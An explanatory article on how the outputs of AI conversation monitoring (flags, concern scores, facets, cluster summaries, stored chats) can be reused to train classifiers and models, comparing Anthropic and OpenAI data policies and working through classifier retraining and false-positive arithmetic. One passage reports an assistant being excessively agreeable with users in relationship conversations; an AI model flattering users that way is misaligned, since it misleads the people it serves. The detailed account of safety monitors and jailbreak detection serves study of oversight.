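# How the outputs of AI conversation monitoring become training data

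## What conversation monitoring produces and how it can become training data

Conversation monitoring is the automated review of what people write to an AI assistant and what the assistant writes back. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run it on production traffic, the real conversations that users have with a deployed assistant. They use it mainly to find violations of their rules, such as spam operations, malware and sexual content involving children. Monitoring produces labels, scores and summaries, as well as a record of which conversations were selected. A developer can reuse any of these outputs to build or test the next model.

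The privacy risk of this reuse depends on what is reused and how. A count of flagged conversations (those that a monitor or a person has marked as possibly breaking the rules) reveals almost nothing about anyone. If a full transcript is used to train a chatbot, the chatbot might later show parts of it to a stranger. Most cases fall between these two, and the easiest way to place them is to follow a single conversation through the system.

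### One conversation and what it leaves behind

In an invented case, a woman applying for an administrative job at a hospital pastes her CV into an assistant and asks for tighter wording. The CV has her name, address and phone number, nine years of employment history, and a line about a fourteen-month gap for medical treatment. The assistant edits the text, but a monitor wrongly flags the exchange as an attempt to track or target a person.

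The mistake is realistic. In *Clio*, a paper on Anthropic's tool for summarizing and grouping conversations, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found that the company's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for CV revisions and job-application advice. They suspect the cause is the personal details in these requests, because such details also appear in the targeting and tracking that Anthropic bans.

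The flag is a label from a safety classifier, a model that gives a conversation a score or assigns it to a category such as "violating" or "not violating". According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are versions of Claude, its assistant, that staff have either prompted or fine-tuned for the task. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5. The CV would presumably get a 1, which would contradict its flag. They looked for this kind of disagreement in groups of conversations with many flags and low ratings, to find out where the classifiers went wrong.

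A monitor may also produce text. A facet is a short model-written answer to one question about one conversation, such as what the user asked for. Tamkin and colleagues instruct the model to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, other proper nouns and identifying details. For the CV, the answer might read: "The user asked for edits to a CV for an administrative post in a hospital, including a shorter explanation of a career gap." This omits the phone number and the medical cause of the gap, but still mentions the gap itself. Anthropic has a second system that summarizes individual interactions, which it built because some abuse is visible only across many of them. For example, a request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm defrauding advertisers.

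Software then groups facets with similar meanings, and a model writes a cluster summary for each group. In the *Clio* design, this summary is a two-sentence description with a name of at most ten words. The applicant's conversation might land in a cluster called "Revise CVs and job applications". Her conversation contributes little to that wording, and possibly nothing, because the model writes the summary from a random sample of 50 facets in the cluster, which may not include hers.

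Finally, monitoring leaves behind the text itself. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a help page for consumer accounts, sets a limit of two years for the inputs and outputs of chats that automated systems flag as violating its rules, and seven years for the classification scores, with exceptions such as legal duties and disputes. As worded, these limits would also apply to chats flagged by mistake. The wrong label on the CV could therefore be kept for five years after the CV itself is deleted.

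### Weights, training and memorization

A language model's output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed when people use the model, so pasting a CV into an assistant for editing doesn't change them. The CV can affect a model's weights only if someone adds it, or something derived from it, to a dataset and later trains a model on that dataset.

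During most training, the model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Anthropic's policy on personal data in training describes a long first stage on very large amounts of text (pre-training) and then a stage that makes the model useful and safe (post-training). Fine-tuning, which is part of post-training, is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Post-training also includes a method in which the model writes several answers, people or other models grade them, and the program adjusts the weights to make highly graded answers more likely.

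Suppose the CV is in a fine-tuning set. Before fine-tuning, the model has no information about the applicant's ten-digit phone number, so it gives each correct digit a probability of about one in ten. Each pass over the CV can raise those probabilities a little. If the model eventually completes the number reliably from her name, it has memorized the number. Memorization means storing details of particular training examples, such as her phone number, in the weights, beyond general patterns such as the tendency of CVs to list the latest job first.

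Anthropic writes in the same policy that models "do not store text like a database" and have no access to the original data after training. This is a fair description of the mechanism, since no file inside the model contains the CV, but it does not settle whether the model can reproduce parts of the CV. Anthropic also notes that removing duplicate passages before training can make a model less likely to reproduce what it was trained on. This implies that models sometimes do reproduce training data, though how often has to be measured in experiments.

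### Where the outputs can go

Some monitoring outputs are used to train the next safety classifier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its moderation system this way. The team drew a large random sample of production data, masked personal information and scored the texts with their newest moderation model. They then selected some texts at random, some with scores above a threshold, and some with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. Annotators labelled these texts, and the team trained a new model on them. The team used the earlier model's scores only to choose texts for annotation. Under this scheme, the mistaken flag on the CV would make the CV more likely to reach an annotator, who could correct the error.

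The trained classifier returns a category or a number, so even if some detail of the CV, such as a street address, left a trace in its weights, it would be hard to recover from the output. This restriction applies to what the classifier returns and not necessarily to its weights, because a fine-tuned version of Claude started out as a model that can write. If staff have only prompted a classifier, they can correct its errors by rewriting the instructions, without changing any weights. Anthropic says in a list of its voluntary commitments that it regularly updates its classifiers based on how people use its models. An update could mean training on users' text, but it could also mean a new prompt or a new threshold.

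Developers can also turn conversations into an evaluation, a set of test inputs with a method for grading a model's responses. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, keep the opening of an old conversation and have an unreleased model write the next reply. In the CV example, the new model would receive the pasted document and the request, and graders would check its edit for undesired behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports using about 1.3 million de-identified conversations, from which names, account numbers and other details that point to a person had been removed. OpenAI says many of its traditional evaluations also draw on production traffic.

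Running an evaluation doesn't change a model's weights, but the results can still influence training because developers act on them. If someone learns that a model misbehaves in one reply out of a thousand and commissions new training data to fix it, they pass on only the rate and perhaps a description of the fault. A CV that appears in a test conversation would become training data only if someone separately decided to train on those conversations.

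Monitoring output carries the most risk when it is used to fine-tune a generative model (one that writes text, such as the assistant itself), because the model can in principle reproduce anything it has memorized for anyone who happens on the right prompt. In the best-documented case, the training data reportedly drew on patterns in users' conversations but not on the conversations themselves. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found excessive agreement with the user in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. Researchers identified how users had pushed back in those conversations, for instance by supplying a flood of one-sided detail, and used these patterns to construct synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model instead of taken from users. Claude wrote two replies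 to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them. Training one model on labels or text from another is called distillation, and most monitoring output could be used for it, since models produce most of that output.

In the same project, Anthropic tested new models by having them continue real chats in which older models had been too agreeable. Users had shared these chats through Anthropic's feedback button. The project therefore used a description of users' behaviour for training and the users' own words for evaluation.

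Developers may want to train on real conversations, even though synthetic text is safer, because other data can miss what users actually write. Anthropic, writing about a classifier for nuclear risks, observed that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic data hardly captures. Markov and colleagues similarly report that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's production traffic, where texts were usually much longer.

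### A label with its text and a label alone

Each example used to train a classifier consists of a text and the label the classifier should return for it. A label logged without its text, such as "violating", can add to a count or help to set a threshold, but it can't teach the classifier which texts to flag. Paired with the CV, that label teaches the classifier that CVs are violating. For most training purposes, a label is therefore useful only if it is kept with the conversation, and the pair is as sensitive as the text.

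The nuclear classifier flagged harmless discussions of current events, and Anthropic recognized them as harmless only at a later step, where several flagged conversations were reviewed together. If a developer had trained the next classifier on the original flags, it would have learned the same mistake.

A score "alone" should also mean a score without an account number. Tamkin and colleagues note that a small number of authorized staff can link the results of safety-focused runs back to individual accounts. A score of 4 linked to a known account is information about a person, even if nobody still has the conversation.

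### Ceilings on what each output can carry

Information theory gives an upper limit for each of these outputs. If an output Y can take N different values, then what it conveys about a conversation X is at most log₂ N bits on average:

I(X; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ N

Here I is the information that the output and the conversation share, and H, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the output is. A yes/no label has two values, so it can carry at most 1 bit of information about the conversation. A five-point score can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

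The number of possible values for a text grows with every token. Taking a round figure of 100,000 tokens for the vocabulary, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a two-sentence facet of 40 tokens can carry at most about 660 bits. In their cost estimates, Tamkin and colleagues allow 100 tokens for a facet and 1,000 for a whole conversation, which would raise the maximum to 1,660 bits and 16,600 bits respectively. Real sentences are highly predictable, so a more sensible estimate is hundreds of bits for a facet, and probably still thousands for a conversation.

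A cluster summary and its name, say 55 tokens in total, could hold about 900 bits. If the cluster has 100 unrelated conversations, that averages about 9 bits per conversation. The average doesn't rule out a summary that repeats one person's facet and ignores the other 99.

Singling out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, as does encoding a random ten-digit phone number. A yes/no label is therefore too small to hold the applicant's phone number, but a 40-token facet could in theory hold twenty such numbers. Only the instruction to the model and any later checks keep them out.

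These figures are upper limits on leakage, not estimates of it. An ordinary facet about CV editing reveals far less than 660 bits about the person who asked. The 1-bit limit for a label is also an average over many conversations, and a rare label can reveal more about a single conversation. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts, so learning that a particular prompt has that label narrows the possible prompts by a factor of 2,500, or about 11 bits. Bits also don't measure harm, since a self-harm label may be more sensitive than a page of employment history.

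### Which flows developers have documented

In the table, "documented" means that a developer has described carrying out the flow, and "declared" means that a developer has said it may or can do so. "Possible only" means that the flow is technically possible but none of the documents cited here describes it.

Anthropic has described several ways that flagged text can be used in training. An archived version of its *Privacy Policy* allowed the company to train models for its Trust and Safety team on flagged conversations, and its current policy on personal data in training lists flagged inputs and outputs among the sources for its models generally. *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions updating reward models, which score a model's answers during training, after monitoring has flagged a problem. Anthropic has also proposed training a new classifier on synthetic jailbreaks (prompts that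 get round a model's safeguards) that resemble ones it has discovered. Tamkin and colleagues write that their findings from clusters of conversations can help to improve classifiers and inform tests before release.

| Output | Ceiling for one conversation | Safety classifier | Evaluation | Fine-tuning set of a generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label or score alone | 1 bit (yes/no); 2.3 bits (five points) | Possible only, through counts or thresholds | Documented: Tamkin and colleagues checked classifiers against concern scores | Possible only, as a guide to what data to write |
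| Facet | Hundreds of bits | Possible only | Possible only | Possible only |
| Cluster summary or other description of a group | Hundreds of bits; about 9 on average in a cluster of 100 | Declared: Tamkin and colleagues | Declared: Tamkin and colleagues | Documented: Anthropic, through synthetic scenarios |
| Stored text, with or without a label | Thousands of bits | Documented: Markov and colleagues | Documented: OpenAI and Anthropic | Declared: Anthropic |

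## Which conversations developers say they may reuse

The terms the applicant accepted are the first factor in whether her CV can move from a monitor's log into a training set. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI may both train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out, and neither trains on business customers' conversations unless the customer agrees. Their exceptions to these rules differ. At Anthropic, a safety flag overrides a consumer's opt-out, so the mistaken flag on the CV could make it available for training even if the applicant had opted out.

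### Defaults and opt-outs

Anthropic used to have the opposite default for consumers. In a policy effective from 19 February 2025, Anthropic promised not to train on users' chats unless the chats were flagged, the user reported them or the user had opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the reversal for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms. The new terms took effect on 8 October 2025, according to Anthropic's log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

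ConductAtlas, another service that tracks companies' terms, has compared the January and July 2026 versions of Anthropic's privacy policy sentence by sentence. Under both versions, Anthropic may train on consumers' conversations with Claude unless they opt out in their account settings, and even after an opt-out it will still use conversations that are flagged for safety review or that users report to the company, for example through its feedback buttons.

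The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores the entire conversation when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A job applicant who clicked thumbs-down on an edit to her CV would therefore be handing over the whole CV. The company says it removes the link to her user ID before using the feedback and doesn't combine the feedback with her other conversations.

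OpenAI makes the same exception for feedback. Its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT users can opt out of training, but that OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation attached to a rating. A policy page with the same title, dated March 2026, describes the opt-out without mentioning this exception. The opt-out applies to new conversations, and neither page covers what happens to earlier ones. Anthropic states on its consumer data storage page that it excludes both old and new chats from future training once the user turns the setting off.

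Both companies also offer a mode for excluding single conversations. Anthropic doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude, and OpenAI doesn't train on Temporary Chats. OpenAI warns on its help page that its coding tool, Codex, has a separate control for training on full environments, which the ChatGPT settings don't affect.

What counts as part of a conversation is less clear when an assistant can fetch documents and emails. In December 2025, Anthropic's consumer help page excluded raw content from connected services such as Google Drive from training, unless someone copied it into the chat. Under the July 2026 policy, data that Claude retrieves from a connected service "becomes part of your Inputs", which Anthropic may train on. The two texts are compatible only if the older exclusion still applies.

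The commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?* rules out training on business customers' data by default, with exceptions for feedback, bug reports and customers who opt in. Unlike the consumer policy, it has no exception for flagged chats. Organizations can opt in, for example, by sharing sessions from the coding tool Claude Code through the scheme described in Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program*.

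*Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes settings that let an organization's owner share the traffic it sends through OpenAI's API, the interface for building other products on OpenAI's models. The settings are all off by default. OpenAI may use the shared data to inform future evaluation and training. In return for sharing, eligible organizations get up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and up to 10 million on smaller ones. Organizations must confirm that they have permission to share the data, but the person who typed it may never see the setting. If the applicant had used a recruitment site built on OpenAI's API, the site's owner would have decided whether to share her conversation.

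| Customer | Default | Changing the default | Exceptions | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | May train | Opt out in account settings; use incognito chats | Flagged chats; feedback | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years if training is on; up to 2 years if flagged |
| Anthropic, business | No training | Opt in, for example through the partner program | Feedback and bug reports | 30 days for ordinary API traffic; up to 2 years if flagged |
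| OpenAI, consumer | May train | Opt out in the privacy portal or settings; use Temporary Chat | Feedback; none stated for flagged chats | Up to 30 days after deletion; longer for safety or legal reasons |
| OpenAI, business | No training | Owner opts in | None stated beyond opt-in sharing | Depends on the customer agreement |

### Anthropic's wording on flagged conversations

Anthropic's February 2025 policy allowed it to use flagged chats to get better at detecting violations and enforcing its rules, including by training models "for use by our Trust and Safety team". Limiting who uses the models matters for privacy, because a model that only an internal team can query can't repeat a CV from a flagged chat to a stranger.

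By January 2026, the corresponding sentence no longer named a team. Anthropic now writes that it "will" use flagged conversations for "model improvement", where it previously wrote "may". It lists three purposes: detecting harmful content, enforcing its policies and advancing AI safety research. Safety research could include training a publicly available Claude model to refuse dangerous requests or to stop agreeing with users too readily, so this sentence alone doesn't keep a flagged chat out of Claude's training.

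Another sentence in the same policy is narrower. ConductAtlas shows that in both 2026 versions Anthropic describes separating flagged content from the user ID to train its "trust and safety internal classification and generative models". The classification models are safety classifiers, but the generative models are harder to identify. In an older, undated policy, Anthropic wrote of "trust and safety classification models and internal generative models", which could include any text-writing model inside the company. The current word order suggests that both types belong to the safety team. Anthropic doesn't explain what the generative models do, though they might write synthetic violations for tests or summarize flagged chats.

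The July 2026 revision widened the range of conversations this sentence covers. It previously covered content flagged for potentially violating the Usage Policy. It now also covers content flagged as harmful or as potentially violating any of Anthropic's policies. The change makes no difference for the CV, because any flag, even a mistaken one, was enough under either wording.

Separating a chat from a user ID is a weaker protection than it may sound. The separation is reversible, because Anthropic reserves the right to re-identify flagged content to enforce its terms against the person responsible. It also doesn't remove personal details from the text of the chat. If a job applicant pastes in her CV, for example, her name and address stay there unless someone removes them in a further step.

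The broadest wording is in Anthropic's policy on personal data in training, which it has renamed the Non-User Privacy Policy. The policy lists flagged inputs and outputs among the sources of personal data for training, alongside web pages, third-party datasets, feedback, opted-in chats and data Anthropic generates itself. It then describes five stages: gathering material, pre-training, making the model helpful and safe, safety testing, and research. Anthropic may use personal data from any of these sources at any stage, use the same data at several stages, and reuse it for newer models. It describes the resulting models as general-purpose models for conversation, writing and coding.

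Read literally, this would allow Anthropic to include the wrongly flagged CV in the pre-training data of a future Claude. Anthropic may not mean this, because the document is mainly for people without accounts, and its introduction refers registered users to the main privacy policy. The sentence covers every source and every stage at once, so it may just be loosely drafted. As late as December 2025, Anthropic's consumer help page also kept the narrow version, with training of models "for use by our Safeguards team". However, the main privacy policy refers readers back to this document for details of the data used to train Anthropic's models, and nothing in that policy clearly rules out the broader use.

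In its summary of the July 2026 changes, Anthropic assures users that they can control whether it uses their conversations to improve its models, but doesn't mention that flagged chats are an exception. People who appear in someone else's conversation, such as a referee named on the CV, have no account setting to change and would have to send Anthropic a request under data protection law.

Some of the July wording may be out of date. The change record in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* (2026) lists a further revision on 12 September 2026 that added eleven sentences and modified two.

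### Retention periods

A developer can train only on text it still has, so retention limits also limit reuse. Anthropic's earliest retention figures are in *Data input controls and audit*, an undated statement from when the company called its rules the Acceptable Use Policy. The table compares them with the consumer retention periods as of July 2026 and the commercial ones in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, as of June 2026.

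| Material | Early statement | Consumer, July 2026 | Commercial, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | 90 days from receipt (consumer); 30 days (business) | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | API: 30 days from receipt; saved chats: up to 30 days after deletion |
| Text of flagged chats | 2 years (consumer); 90 days (business) | 2 years | 2 years |
| Classification scores | 7 years | 7 years for flagged chats | 7 years for flagged chats |
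| Feedback | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Chats with training switched on | No period given | 5 years, de-identified | No period given |

The limit for flagged business text has grown from 90 days to two years, while the limit for feedback has halved. An older version of *About the Development Partner Program* gives a separate two-year limit for the coding sessions that organizations share.

These periods can overlap for a single conversation. Suppose the applicant left the training setting on and a monitor flagged her CV on 1 December 2026. The two-year limit would end in December 2028, but a de-identified copy could stay in Anthropic's training pipelines until December 2031, and the score could stay until December 2033. These are maximums, with exceptions for legal duties and for combating violations.

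It isn't clear that the two-year limit covers copies in training datasets. In the Non-User Privacy Policy, Anthropic gives no number of years for training data. It lists considerations instead, such as how long the data remains useful for future models, how long models trained on it stay in service, and whether the company needs it to reproduce or explain a model's behaviour. If this standard applies to flagged text in a training set, the text could outlast the copy in the monitoring system. Anthropic doesn't say which of the two takes precedence. (What a user can have deleted after training is a separate matter, which depends partly on the courts.)

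Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) has also required the company to keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. The rule applies even to organizations that previously had zero data retention, an arrangement under which Anthropic didn't store this data. It first covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share an underlying model. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* also listed versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

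Anthropic stores the data to detect misuse spread over many requests, such as Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Flagged data would then presumably come under the two-year limit for commercial customers.

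Anthropic has relaxed the rule for some customers. Eligible organizations can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's real-time classifiers run in either case, so a conversation can still receive a label even when nobody keeps its text.

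The evidence on whether Anthropic may train on this 30-day data is second-hand. A commenter in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes the company as promising not to use it "to train new Claude models, or for any non-safety-related purpose". If the quotation is accurate, the promise rules out training the next assistant on the data but not necessarily the next safety classifier, since detecting misuse is a safety purpose. However, Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, and the quotation doesn't specify whether a newly fine-tuned classifier counts as a "new Claude model".

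### OpenAI's opt-out and safety classifiers

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has not published an exception for flagged chats. In its pages on model improvement and its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI does not say whether it may train safety classifiers on the conversations of people who have opted out.

There is a good argument that OpenAI's opt-out covers safety classifiers. OpenAI labels the option "do not train on my content" and promises not to train its models on new conversations after the user selects it, and a safety classifier is a model. OpenAI also names feedback as an exception, and a company that lists one exception would normally be expected to list any others.

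The Europe policy gives some support to the opposite reading. OpenAI treats preventing misuse there as a separate purpose, for which it may monitor any content on its platforms, and doesn't tie it to the training setting. Its example of improving its services is training "the models that power ChatGPT", which doesn't obviously include a separate moderation model. OpenAI may also use de-identified data for any purpose in the policy, including research, and doesn't say whether opting out prevents a conversation from being de-identified and used this way.

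The first reading fits the plain wording of the promise better, but it relies on the absence of an exception, not on a statement about classifiers. Markov and colleagues built a moderation system from production data, but they described it in 2022, well before the current terms, so it doesn't settle the question. OpenAI has a separate policy for the United States, effective 10 September 2026. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, users there can also opt out of training.

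OpenAI is less specific than Anthropic about how long it keeps flagged material. Under the Europe policy, it removes deleted conversations within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account for training. If it bans content or an account for breaking its rules, it may keep the data longer to protect its services, with no stated maximum.

### Permission and practice

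A privacy policy that permits a use of data is weak evidence that the company uses data that way. Lawyers often reserve more rights than a company needs, partly so that it doesn't have to issue new terms for each new use of old data. Statements about what a company already does are stronger evidence, and both companies make some. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it", except for users who opt out. OpenAI doesn't say there how many conversations it uses or what it removes from them.

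Anthropic likewise uses the present tense when it describes separating flagged content from user IDs to train its safety team's models. We can reasonably conclude that this training happens, even though Anthropic names no dataset or model. The evidence that flagged chats are used to train Claude itself is much weaker. It depends on the word "may" in the Non-User Privacy Policy and on a broad reading of "AI safety research", and neither shows that Anthropic has ever trained a public model on a flagged conversation.

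Two laws require developers to publish more about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, and the official template includes a section on data from users. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to describe their training datasets in general terms, including whether they contain personal information. These disclosures can confirm that a developer trained on users' conversations, but the developer needn't say how many of those conversations were flagged or came from people who had opted out. The laws might not cover a classifier that returns only labels, because it is neither a general-purpose model nor a generative one.

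## Training safety classifiers on flagged conversations

A safety classifier needs regular updates because users make new kinds of requests, the developer revises its rules, and mistakes such as the flag on the CV are discovered. One way to update it is a loop like the one OpenAI's moderation team described, in which the current classifier helps choose the conversations used to train the next one.

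### The loop, step by step

The current classifier first scores a large batch of traffic by estimating the probability that each text breaks a particular rule. In one experiment, Markov and colleagues scored 500,000 production samples per round. Annotators can't read that many, so the developer has to pick a few thousand.

Active learning means picking the examples whose labels are likely to teach the model most. A common version, uncertainty sampling, takes the texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least sure. With the usual penalty for yes/no tasks, the strength of the correction from one example is |p − y|, where p is the score and y is the label (1 for violating, 0 for harmless). If the scores are accurate probabilities, the expected correction is

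p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 for a text with a score of 0.5, but only about 0.04 for one with a score of 0.98. Labelling a text that the classifier already gets right with near certainty barely changes the classifier.

Uncertainty sampling misses the classifier's confident mistakes. If the CV scored 0.98 and an annotator labelled it harmless, the correction would be 0.98, but uncertainty sampling would never have picked it. The CV would reach an annotator only through the separate selection of high-scoring texts that Markov and colleagues also used. Both selections would miss a real violation that scored 0.02, and only their random sample could catch it. A developer who trains only on flagged conversations therefore gets no examples of violations the classifier missed.

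Texts selected by score can be very repetitive. Tamkin and colleagues found many accounts using an identical complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and a classifier that flags one copy will probably flag most of them. Removing duplicates stops one campaign from dominating the training set. It also keeps copies of training texts out of the test set, where they would make the classifier look better than it is. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available classifier, addresses this overlap by keeping linked records on the same side of the train-test split. Markov and colleagues used a milder correction for repetition. They grouped samples by metadata and weighted each group by the square root of its size, so a group a hundred times larger than another got only ten times the weight.

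Annotators then label the selected texts using written instructions. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions on borderline cases and had auditors check the labels. Simple agreement between annotators and auditors was a poor measure of quality, because an annotator who marked every text harmless would have been right on about 97% of randomly chosen texts. For each category, the auditors instead checked 10 texts that annotators had marked as undesired and 10 that the model had scored above 50%.

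To find remaining errors, the team periodically split the training set in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. The team suspected a labelling error wherever a text's score contradicted its label. If more than 30% of an audited sample of these suspect texts was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all of the suspect texts. This method should work better for scattered errors than for consistent ones. If annotators had marked every CV as violating, both models would have learned that rule and their scores would have matched the labels.

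The team fine-tuned a small GPT model to return a score for each of eight categories instead of text. They then checked which words it relied on by deleting tokens from training examples until the score fell below 0.8. This shortened the examples from 722 characters to 16 on average. In a few cases, the remaining text was long and close to the original example, which the team took as a hint that the classifier had memorized it.

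Finally, the developer sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags a conversation. A threshold of 0.5 would usually be too low, because the training set contains a much larger share of violations than real traffic does. Suppose 40% of the training examples are violating but only 0.1% of traffic is, and the texts in each class are otherwise alike. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a text in real traffic is violating:

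odds in traffic = odds from the score × (0.001 / 0.999) ÷ (0.4 / 0.6)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a conversation is harmful in the training set, but only about 0.0135 to 1 in real traffic, or a probability of 1.3%. The developer therefore needs a sample with the same mix as real traffic to see how many harmless conversations each threshold would flag. Once deployed, the new classifier scores the next batch of conversations, and the process repeats.

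### What production data added at OpenAI

Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random sampling by running the loop once with each. Both runs started with 6,000 labelled public examples and added about 2,000 production samples in each of three rounds. About 40% of the actively selected samples fell into at least one undesired category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. In a round of 2,000, that is about 800 examples of violations instead of 68, including about 198 examples of violence instead of 10. After three rounds, active learning had improved the classifier more than random sampling in every category.

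A separate comparison shows how much the production data helped. The team trained one classifier on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic examples, and a third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled production samples. The table gives each classifier's area under the precision-recall curve on production traffic for four categories. The area runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the classifier ranks undesired texts above harmless ones.

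| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic data | Plus production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the synthetic data. The team designed those 69,000 examples mainly to stop the classifier from treating any mention of certain groups as hateful, so they weren't likely to help much with detecting self-harm. Even for hate, the production samples improved performance more than twice as much as the synthetic ones. The test texts also came from production traffic, which favours training data from the same source, but the classifier has to handle that traffic.

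Adding more synthetic text made the classifier worse. The team generated twice as many examples as they had labelled ones, and took each label from the prompt instead of an annotator. They suspected that errors in these labels harmed the performance of a model that already had plenty of good data.

### Current practice and labels written by models

Later accounts are less detailed. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company can run several classifiers on a conversation at once, each for a specific type of harm. Updates can draw on outside advice as well as traffic. Anthropic's *Executive Summary* of its voluntary commitments mentions that it updated its classifiers after Thorn, a child-safety organization, advised it on common signs of grooming.

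OpenAI has developed models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that depend less on labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that a traditional classifier isn't given the written policy and has to infer it from the labels, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as input each time they classify a text. OpenAI developed them from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that this tool lets the company change its policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier.

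This could reduce the need for users' conversations but hasn't removed it. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still perform better, so a developer with that many labelled conversations still has a reason to train on them.

A larger model can also take over the annotators' work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes as its input the numbers an assistant computes internally while it writes. As training targets, they used the scores of a larger classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. A score used this way is a soft label, such as 0.8, where a hard label would be simply yes or no. For a soft label q and a prediction p, the penalty is

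−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals q, so the small classifier does best by copying the large one, including its mistakes. If the large classifier gives CVs a score of 0.8, training pushes the small one towards 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic conversations and found that soft labels worked about as well as the hard labels from their synthetic data pipeline. The same technique would work on flagged conversations. Annotators would no longer have to read users' chats, but they also wouldn't be there to notice that a flagged CV, for example, might not be a violation.

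### Comparing flags with a model's concern scores

A second model can help find a classifier's mistakes, provided it doesn't make the same ones. Tamkin and colleagues compared 1-to-5 concern ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the flags of Anthropic's classifiers. For each cluster in a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, they calculated the average rating and the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation between the two was 0.71.

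A correlation of 0.71 means that the concern ratings account for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters (0.71² ≈ 0.50). The two methods broadly agree on which kinds of conversation are worrying, but they can still differ considerably on particular clusters. Because the correlation compares cluster averages, it doesn't show how often the methods agree about individual conversations.

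Clusters with many flags and low ratings pointed to false positives, meaning harmless conversations flagged by mistake. Besides CVs and job applications, these included:

- programming questions, often related to security or networking
- combat statistics for creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons, which list weapons, attacks and damage
- requests for help with choosing profile pictures and headshots.

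The opposite pattern suggested false negatives, or missed violations. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, although Anthropic's rules forbid such translations. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored" novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's rating as the correct answer in this comparison. They had found the ratings reliable in tests, but the rater, like Anthropic's classifiers, was a version of Claude. If both miss the same kind of violation, the comparison won't reveal the error. It is therefore useful for finding types of error for people to check, but it can't establish how many flags are wrong overall.

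### Why most flagged conversations can be innocent

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false flags when violations are rare. Suppose a developer monitors 10 million conversations, of which 0.1% (10,000) are violating. The classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations. It then produces:

- 9,000 true flags (90% of 10,000)
- 99,900 false flags (1% of 9,990,000).

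About 92% of the 108,900 flagged conversations are harmless. The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless conversations, but there are 999 harmless conversations for every violation, so false flags far outnumber true ones.

The table shows what happens if the developer lowers the false-positive rate and everything else stays the same.

| False-positive rate | False flags | All flags | Share innocent |
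|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,900 | 108,900 | 92% |
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 18,990 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 999 | 9,999 | 10% |

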